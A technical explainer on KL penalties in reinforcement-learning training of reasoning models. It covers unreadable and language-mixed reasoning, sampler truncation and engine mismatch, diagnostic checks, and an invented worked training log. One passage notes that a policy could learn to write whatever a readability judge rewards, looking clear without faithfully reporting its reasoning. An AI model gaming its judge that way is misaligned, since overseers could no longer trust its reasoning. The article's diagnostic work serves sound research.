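Differences in size, training data and style between the models in the table are evidently large enough to hide any effect of the KL penalty. DeepSeek made the distilled model by fine-tuning a smaller model on R1's responses, with no reinforcement learning, yet it ranks seven places below R1. The table is therefore not good evidence for the penalty, even though R1 had one and ranked third, while Mistral's recipe had none and Magistral Small ranked last.

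Transfer utility also measures something narrower than readability. Magistral Small's responses were among the shortest, and a short response may skip steps that a small model needs but a person doesn't. Roytburg and colleagues found that the correlation with accuracy hardly changed, at −0.37, after they controlled for length, so length isn't the whole explanation.

Sullivan and Koller compared training methods more directly. They trained three base models, each with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics. They trained each model five times with DAPO, which has no KL penalty, and five times with supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. Three other models then predicted the final answer of each response from parts of it, without access to the question. More correct predictions mean that the reasoning is easier to follow.

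The table gives the difference between the two methods, summed over all partial responses. Negative numbers mean reasoning from reinforcement learning was harder to follow. The last column compares checkpoints with similar accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy after RL | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Difference, best checkpoints | Difference, similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.28 |
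| Gemma | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.01 |

Sullivan and Koller attribute the exception to what each model had to learn. The Qwen base model often reached the right answer but then kept writing new questions, so it mainly had to learn to stop. Llama and Gemma had to learn to solve the problems. They conclude that wording drifts when a model has to discover new behaviour, which is also when reinforcement learning is most useful.

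This is the best evidence that reinforcement learning without a KL penalty can make reasoning harder to follow. It doesn't isolate the penalty, because the runs with clearer reasoning had human-written solutions to imitate. The models are also tiny, and all except Qwen are wrong most of the time. The rollouts used temperatures of 0.3 or 0.5, which would by themselves cause drift if the training code didn't apply the same temperature.

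### Does accuracy require unreadable reasoning?

Sullivan and Koller also prove two results that bear on the penalty. The first is that rewarding only the final answer allows unlimited drift, since a policy can put any text before a correct answer and still earn full reward. Their definition of reinforcement learning doesn't include a KL penalty, and adding one changes the result. As an earlier section showed, the best policy under the penalty keeps the reference model's relative probabilities among equally rewarded responses. At any positive β, that policy would therefore favor garbled correct solutions over clear ones no more than the reference model does.

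The other, less encouraging result is that loosening any limit on drift allows a higher reward. The paper takes this to suggest that developers can't keep reasoning readable without sacrificing performance.

The proof is sound, but this conclusion doesn't follow because they define drift as KL(human‖model), the average log-ratio over text that people would write, including their wrong answers. A model that never gives those wrong answers has infinite drift, however clearly it writes. If people solve a problem half the time, and a model writes exactly as they do but is right more often, its drift is above zero even though its reasoning is just as easy to read.

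| Model's error rate | KL(human‖model) | KL(model‖human) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 1% | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| One in a million | 6.21 | 0.69 |
| 0 | Infinite | 0.69 |

The last column measures KL divergence in the same direction as the usual penalty. By this measure, a model that always writes a correct human solution is only 0.69 nats from human text. If people solved the problem once in a thousand attempts, the divergence would be 6.9 nats, which would lower the reward by 0.007 points at β = 0.001.

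Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that all of the drift in their proof could come from the answers. They reply that a human-like wrong solution followed by a right answer would no longer mean what it appears to mean. That is true, but the model could write the right solution instead. Their argument is stronger for problems that people can't solve, because there may be no human solution to make more likely. They have not yet tested the result experimentally.

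### Why reasoning text becomes strange

Researchers and commentators have offered several explanations for strange reasoning text. They disagree about whether the text does anything useful, and how much a KL penalty could help depends largely on whether it does.

The simplest explanation is that the wording drifts because nothing checks it. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought* argues that o3's phrase is unlikely to be an efficient code, because efficient codes don't repeat a word for no reason. Sullivan and Koller have some indirect support for this view. When they asked models from separate runs to read each other's reasoning, Llama and Gemma models trained by reinforcement learning understood each other less well than the fine-tuned ones did. If strange wording were the best way to solve the problems, we would expect runs from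 the same starting model to develop similar wording.

Others think the strange text helps the model reason. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) identifies reinforcement learning with checkable rewards as the stage that triggers mixing between English and Chinese, and argues that mixing may be a useful strategy. *Logic-RL* speculates that some Chinese tokens put the network in a state that makes the next steps easier. DeepSeek's language reward slightly reduced coding performance, which fits this idea, though any additional objective might cause a loss of that size.

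Jose found that accuracy dropped considerably when models had to continue without the unreadable parts of their reasoning. This suggests that the models were using those parts, but deleting text also leaves a broken passage unlike anything in their training data, which could lower accuracy even if the deleted text was useless. When Jose drew 100 responses to each of 100 questions, readability and correctness had little overall correlation. The unreadable text may help in some cases without being better than a clear version of the same reasoning.

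Strange phrases may also be left over from early training. Under GRPO, a phrase can become common just because it happened to appear in early successes, though it may even have helped at first. Once it is common, nothing removes it unless it starts to cause wrong answers.

Training after reinforcement learning could also make reasoning harder to read. Some commentators suspect that OpenAI's later safety fine-tuning increased the repetition in o3's reasoning. Outsiders can't check this without access to the model from before that fine-tuning.

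Finally, the cause may be in the sampling. R1 at the faulty host is the clearest case, but temperature matters during training as well. DeepSeek lowered it from 1 to 0.7 for R1's second reinforcement learning stage because higher temperatures produced incoherent text. Mistral settled on 1.0 for Magistral Small, since lower values reduced variety and higher ones made the output incoherent. (DeepSeek later credited top-p sampling with a replayed mask with keeping language consistent.)

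The explanations make different predictions about a KL penalty with a readable, fixed reference.

| Explanation | Expected effect of the penalty |
|---|---|
| Unchecked drift | Clearer reasoning, with almost no loss of accuracy |
| Useful mixing or shorthand | Clearer reasoning only if β is large enough to outweigh the benefit, and then lower accuracy |
| Leftover habits | Slow removal of the habit, unless a reset has already copied it into the reference |
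| Later fine-tuning | None, since the damage comes afterwards |
| Faulty hosting | None, since the trained model itself is sound |

In the previous section's example, the penalty for choosing a wrong-language word was about 0.007 points at β = 0.001. The policy therefore does better by using the word if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 0.7 percentage points.

Several of these causes can operate in one model, and the evidence doesn't rule any of them out in general. Hosting clearly accounts for much of the worst R1 text in Jose's data. Drift and usefulness both remain plausible explanations for R1-Zero's language mixing.

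### The penalty compared with rewards and fine-tuning

A small KL penalty can discourage words in the wrong language as strongly as a direct language reward. Suppose a response has 1,000 words, and the policy writes a word in the wrong language 5% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the reference. The table shows how much each method lowers the reward for choosing one such word over an ordinary one, assuming each word is a single token and ignoring normalisation.

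| Method | Reduction per word |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's language reward | 0.001 |
| k1 in reward, β = 0.001, original reference | 0.004 |
| k3 in loss, β = 0.001, original reference | 0.001 |
| Either penalty, just after a reference reset | 0 |

In a response of 10,000 words, the language reward's effect per word falls to 0.0001, while the effects of the penalties stay the same. By this calculation, R1-Zero might have mixed languages less if DeepSeek had kept a fixed reference model that wrote in one language.

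The KL penalty also discourages useful changes, as the Skywork runs showed at the same β. A language reward depends only on which language the words are in, so the policy can still learn new ways to reason. The language reward also keeps working until no foreign words remain, whereas the penalty weakens as the policy approaches the reference.

However, a language reward doesn't discourage nonsense in a single language, such as "Disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions." A KL penalty would, because an ordinary model would assign that phrase a very low probability. A broader readability reward could too, but it would require building a judge. Existing reward models may not be suitable, since Roytburg and colleagues found that the scores of open reward models didn't track transfer utility. The policy could also learn to write whatever the judge scores highly, which might make its reasoning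 look clear without making it a faithful account of how the model reached its answer.

Supervised fine-tuning gives the policy a readable style before reinforcement learning begins. For R1, DeepSeek collected correct, well-formatted responses from R1-Zero. People rewrote some in a more natural, conversational style, then a model rewrote more in the same style and people checked the results. DeepSeek also had a model translate reasoning that mixed languages into the language of the question. After fine-tuning on these few thousand examples, the model scored 59.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero. Reinforcement learning with the language reward raised the score to 74.0%, and the finished R1 reached 79.8%. R1 therefore matched R1-Zero while writing more readably, although it also had much more training data.

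*AdaMame* measured how often a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model used more than one language in its reasoning on translated school mathematics problems.

| Method | Responses with more than one language |
|---|---|
| Original model | 56.7% |
| Instructions in the prompt | 49.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 35.4% |
| Fine-tuning, then *AdaMame*'s version of GRPO | 33.2% |

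Fine-tuning made by far the largest difference here, and the reinforcement learning that followed changed little. But the effect of fine-tuning doesn't always last as well as this. In DeepSeek's test of the language reward, the model without the reward had also been fine-tuned on readable examples, and its language consistency still declined during reinforcement learning.

The methods work best together because each covers a weakness of another. Fine-tuning produces a readable starting model, and a frozen copy of it serves as the reference that the KL penalty keeps the policy close to. A word-level language reward can then reduce language mixing without a larger β. If the penalty limits accuracy, a developer can lower β or drop the penalty and keep the other two methods, but shouldn't expect them to prevent nonsense written in a single language.

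## Checking a training run for these faults

Most of these faults show up in metrics the training code already computes, but no single metric reveals them all. Three checks can be run before the first update, each in a few minutes. After that, finding faults requires logging the right metrics and reading the generated text.

### Before the first update

The first check is to score a few hundred generated responses with both the policy and the reference model and compute the log-ratio of every token. If the reference is a copy of the policy, every log-ratio should be zero apart from rounding. The largest absolute value matters as well as the mean, because positive and negative errors cancel in the mean. A nonzero result usually has a simple cause, such as the wrong checkpoint, dropout left on in one model, a different prompt template, or a temperature that the code applies to only one of the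 two models.

This check can't detect truncation, but temporarily flattening the policy can reveal it. To do this, you set the sampling temperature to 2 and divide the policy's logits by 2 in the training code, leaving the reference and all other settings unchanged. Without truncation, the mean of k1 should then match the full-vocabulary sum. For example, if the reference is the first policy in the soup example and the policy is the same distribution at temperature 2, the exact KL is 0.07 nats. Plain sampling also gives a mean k1 of 0.07, while top-k sampling with k = 2 gives −0.21.

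The second check compares the sampler's probabilities, μ, with the trainer's, π. Most teams generate rollouts with one program, such as vLLM, and compute gradients with another, and the two give slightly different probabilities even with the same weights. The average of log μ − log π over the sampled tokens estimates KL(μ‖π). Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?*, measured 0.0008 nats per token for unmodified vLLM with 16-bit weights. Distinguishing a value that small from zero takes about 10,000 tokens. The code should store the log-probabilities at 32 bits, because bfloat16 represents numbers between 1 and 2 only in steps of about 0.008.

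Yu and colleagues mainly studied distillation, but they also trained with two reinforcement learning methods, which failed at about 12 and 60 times the standard mismatch, or roughly 0.01 and 0.05 nats per token. These figures come from one 7-billion-parameter model, so they are a rough guide at best. Anyone who wants to generate rollouts at lower precision can copy their test, in which the low-precision sampler generates responses and the standard one rescores the same tokens with the same weights. Testing six configurations took 24 minutes on one GPU.

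The comparison can look perfect even when the sampler truncates, because vLLM by default returns log-probabilities from before truncation. The third check is therefore to print the sampling settings at the point where the program calls the sampler, after it has filled in defaults. The run's configuration file may not mention a top-k that came from the model's configuration file. The printed list should cover temperature, top-k, top-p, min-p, minimum length, repetition penalties and banned tokens. Some developers now block truncation that the trainer can't reproduce. Wang and colleagues cite an October 2026 change to PyTorch's torchtitan that rejects any top-p below 1 until the trainer can replay the truncation.

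Counting low-ranked tokens in the rollouts can show whether truncation matches the sampling settings. The check requires each sampled token's rank under the policy and the total probability the policy gave to tokens outside its top 50 at that position. If that probability averages 0.5%, 100,000 tokens sampled directly from the policy should include about 500 from outside the top 50. If there are none, something is truncating the distribution.

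### Why the two engines disagree

Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Sampling and training programs use different orders, different low-level routines and sometimes different precision. In *Rethinking Training—Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that the resulting differences between the two programs stay close to zero in an ordinary model. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, also occasionally produce very large differences, because a tiny error can change which subnetworks run.

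Large mismatches can occur in ordinary models too. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares the log-probabilities that the trainer and the sampler give the tokens of one sentence from Qwen3-8B. They nearly match at most positions, but at one position the most likely token differs. The trainer gave a colon and a line break a probability of 0.56 there, while the sampler continued the sentence.

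A single token like this can start a collapse. *LongCat-Next* (2026), Meituan's report on a model for text, images and audio, describes tokens that had a probability above 0.4 under the sampler but about 0.01 under the trainer. For the other tokens in those responses, the two probabilities differed by about 0.001. The text after such a token became unreliable, training made improbable tokens more likely, and entropy rose sharply as rollouts filled with garbled text. Importance weights delayed this by only a few steps. Meituan then discarded every response in which any token's probability differed between sampler and trainer by more than a set threshold, along with responses of unusually high entropy.

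These tokens would barely change the average mismatch. Each has a log-ratio of about 3.7 nats, so ten of them in a batch of 500,000 tokens add 0.00007 to the mean, less than a tenth of its normal value. The largest probability difference in each batch is a much better way to detect them.

The mismatch also grows during training. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model without a KL penalty, and mismatch and accuracy both worsened at about step 300. Average response length had jumped from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 near step 110, so monitoring it would have given nearly 200 steps' warning. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth suppressed the mismatch. They suggest multiplying the step at which length jumps by 1.8, then halving the learning rate at intervals of that many steps until it reaches a tenth of its starting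 value. This schedule stabilised both models they tried, but a first cut at step 250 came too late for the smaller one.

When rollouts come from older weights, some of the mismatch is staleness. Yang and colleagues separate the two by rescoring the rollout in the trainer with the weights that generated it:

log π_now − log μ = (log π_now − log π_then) + (log π_then − log μ)

The first bracket is the effect of the updates since then, and the second is the difference between the programs. They also warn that changing the GPU generation can alter the KL between trainer and sampler by orders of magnitude, so a baseline from one cluster may not hold on another.

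### Telling an engine difference from truncation

The size of a negative KL usually shows whether an engine difference could have caused it. As an earlier section showed, the mean of k1 is KL(μ‖π_ref) − KL(μ‖π), so it can't fall below −KL(μ‖π). If the engine difference, KL(μ‖π), is 0.0008 nats per token, it can't push the logged KL below −0.0008, so a logged value of −0.1 has another cause.

Rounding errors scatter the ratio π/μ on both sides of 1, whereas truncation makes it equal to the kept mass, which is never above 1. *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (2026) lists the mismatch statistics that the VeRL library logs at every step, including chi2_token, the average squared ratio minus 1. This is a variance as long as the ratio averages 1. Ordinary rounding at the level above gives about +0.002. A kept mass of 0.99 gives about −0.02, and a variance can't be negative.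 This check works only if the sampler's log-probabilities include the truncation. If they don't, counting the tokens outside the top 50 still works.

### What to log during training

| Quantity | Warning sign | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Mean KL per response, with standard error | Several standard errors below zero | A few ruined tokens, and text the sampler never draws |
| KL by token position | Negative only before a fixed position, or only after the end-of-text token | Late positions reflect only the longest responses |
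| Kept mass | Well below the reference model's | Changes among the kept tokens |
| Entropy over the full vocabulary | A fast rise or fall | Nonsense that the policy writes confidently |
| Response length, and share of responses that end properly | A sudden jump in length | Text that gets worse at the same length |
| KL term's contribution to the reward | Positive on average | Faults in a penalty that is in the loss |
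| Largest sampler–trainer probability difference | A new spike | Truncation, if the log-probabilities exclude it |
| Repeated four-word sequences | A rise | Gibberish that never repeats |
| Share of words in the wrong language | A rise | Nonsense in the right language |
| Perplexity under a separate model | A sharp move in either direction | Short bursts of nonsense |

Kept mass is worth logging even when sampling without truncation, as the total probability of a fixed number of top tokens, such as the policy's 50 most likely. It falls if training moves probability into the tail.

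Rising entropy can be an early warning. When Wang and colleagues counted over-length responses as failures under truncation, entropy rose from about 0.30 nats at the start to more than 0.5 by step 17 for every seed. They also recommend logging the sharpness gap δ, which rose more than tenfold before entropy neared its peak.

Hugging Face's PPO code logs two versions of entropy, one computed from the sampled tokens' log-probabilities and summed over the response, the other computed from the full distribution and averaged over tokens. Under plain sampling, the two should roughly agree once the first is divided by response length. Under top-k sampling with k = 2, the first soup policy gives 0.96 nats from sampled tokens and 1.33 from the full distribution. The comparison doesn't reveal top-k sampling when the policy is nearly flat, because every token then has about the same log-probability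 and the two values agree anyway.

Interpreting the KL term's logged contribution requires knowing the sign convention. In Hugging Face's manual, the non-score reward is β times the KL and is subtracted from the score, so by that definition a negative value increases the total reward. Other code may log the same quantity with the opposite sign.

The readability measures are crude, and each raises false alarms. A mathematical solution may repeat an equation for good reason, and names or notation can be mistaken for foreign words. Perplexity needs both a lower and an upper limit, because a loop in which every token has a probability of 0.95 has a perplexity of only 1.05. Short bursts of nonsense barely affect the perplexity of a whole response. If a 1,000-token response has an average log-probability of −1 nat per token, replacing five tokens with nonsense at −12 nats each raises perplexity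 by less than 6%. The worst 50-token window in each response is therefore more informative than the average.

### Sampling one checkpoint twice

The most direct test for damage hidden by truncation needs no logs. It compares two sets of responses from one checkpoint to the same prompts, one generated with the run's own settings and the other at temperature 1 with no truncation and no minimum length. The reference model should be tested the same way, because plain sampling makes any model's text a little rougher.

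It helps to shuffle the four sets and read them without knowing which is which. If the policy gets much worse without truncation and the reference only slightly worse, training has moved probability into the tail. If the policy's text is bad both with and without truncation, the reward or a loop is a more likely cause. If the run used mask replay, rough samples without truncation are not a fault as long as the finished model will use the same truncation.

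Fifty responses per set are enough for a first look, because a failure that affects 5% of responses has a 92% chance of appearing at least once. Reading the responses also catches mistakes unrelated to KL, such as a length limit that cuts answers short or a bug in post-processing, which Hugging Face's FAQ describes as very hard to see in metrics but obvious in the text.

### A worked example

This log is invented. The run uses PPO with k1 in the reward and β = 0.05, and each batch has 512 responses of exactly 50 tokens. The configuration doesn't set top-k. Kept mass here is the total probability of the policy's 50 most likely tokens.

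| Step | Total reward | Reward-model score | KL per response (± standard error) | Kept mass | Entropy (nats) | Sampler–trainer KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.95 | 2.2 | 0.0008 |
| 200 | 0.8 | 0.9 | +2.0 ± 0.1 | 0.94 | 2.2 | 0.0008 |
| 400 | 1.3 | 1.1 | −4.6 ± 0.1 | 0.80 | 3.4 | 0.0009 |
| 600 | 2.4 | 1.0 | −28 ± 0.2 | 0.50 | 5.9 | 0.0009 |
| 800 | 4.6 | 0.9 | −74 ± 0.3 | 0.20 | 8.0 | 0.0010 |

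The reward-model score peaks at step 400 and then falls. Total reward still rises at every checkpoint, so someone who watched only that column would let the run continue. By step 800, the KL term supplies 3.7 of the 4.6 points of total reward.

At step 400 the KL is −0.092 nats per token, which is 46 standard errors below zero, so noise can't explain it. The engine mismatch of 0.0009 can't either, because it is about 100 times too small. Padding isn't involved, because every response fills all 50 positions.

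The remaining possibility is that the sampler differs from the policy because of truncation, temperature or a minimum length. Kept mass and entropy show that the policy is moving probability out of its top 50 tokens. At step 400, 20% of the probability is outside the top 50, so plain sampling should have drawn about 5,100 of the batch's 25,600 tokens from there. Suppose the batch contains none. A different temperature or a minimum length would still let some of those tokens through, so the cause is top-k sampling with k at or below 50. Printing the active settings then shows k = 50, inherited from a default. The same count at step 0 would also have been zero, when about 1,280 such tokens were expected.

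Summed over the full vocabulary, the true KL at the five checkpoints is 0, 2.4, 10, 44 and 96 nats. With those values, the total rewards would have been 0, 0.8, 0.6, −1.2 and −3.9, so the policy was best around step 200. At step 800, a response sampled without truncation is gibberish. About 40 of its 50 tokens come from outside the top 50, compared with two or three for the reference model.

Restarting from step 200 with top-k switched off fixes the run. This discards 600 steps of training but lowers the reward-model score by at most 0.2 points.

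### Symptoms, causes and repairs

Several causes can produce the same symptom, so the test in the third column should come before the repair.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Deciding test | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL isn't zero before the first update | Wrong reference, dropout, or different prompt formatting | Compare both models' log-probabilities on one response, token by token | Correct the loading or scoring code |
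| KL slightly negative early on, within two standard errors | Too few tokens | Average over more batches | None needed |
| KL far below zero at all positions | Truncation or an unmatched temperature | Count sampled tokens outside the top 50, and sample one checkpoint twice | Plain sampling or mask replay, from an earlier checkpoint |
| KL negative only before a fixed position | Minimum length | Check the probability of the end-of-text token there | Remove the minimum and penalise short answers in the reward |
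| KL negative only after the end-of-text token | Padding included in the penalty | Recompute with those positions masked | Mask the padding |
| KL looks normal but changing β has no effect | k1 in the loss | Train a drifted checkpoint on the penalty alone and see whether KL falls | Put k1 in the reward |
| Entropy rises or falls fast with β = 0 | Training code ignores truncation or temperature | Repeat 20 to 50 steps with plain sampling at temperature 1 | Plain sampling, or mask replay with a matched temperature |
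| Garbled words and spikes in sampler–trainer difference | Different numerics in the two engines | Rescore the same tokens with the same weights | Higher precision, a lower learning rate, or discarding the affected responses |
| Sampler–trainer KL grows with the age of the rollouts | Stale weights | Rescore with the weights that wrote the rollout | Update the sampler's weights more often |
| Reward-model score rises, text gets worse, KL is large and positive | Reward model overrates the text | Ask people or an unrelated judge to rate samples | Better reward model, larger β or an earlier stop |
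| Length and repetition jump while KL per token stays low | Loops | Count responses that never end | Penalise unfinished or repetitive responses |
| Text is bad on one server only | Faulty hosting | Rerun a benchmark with a known score | Fix the server and leave the model alone |
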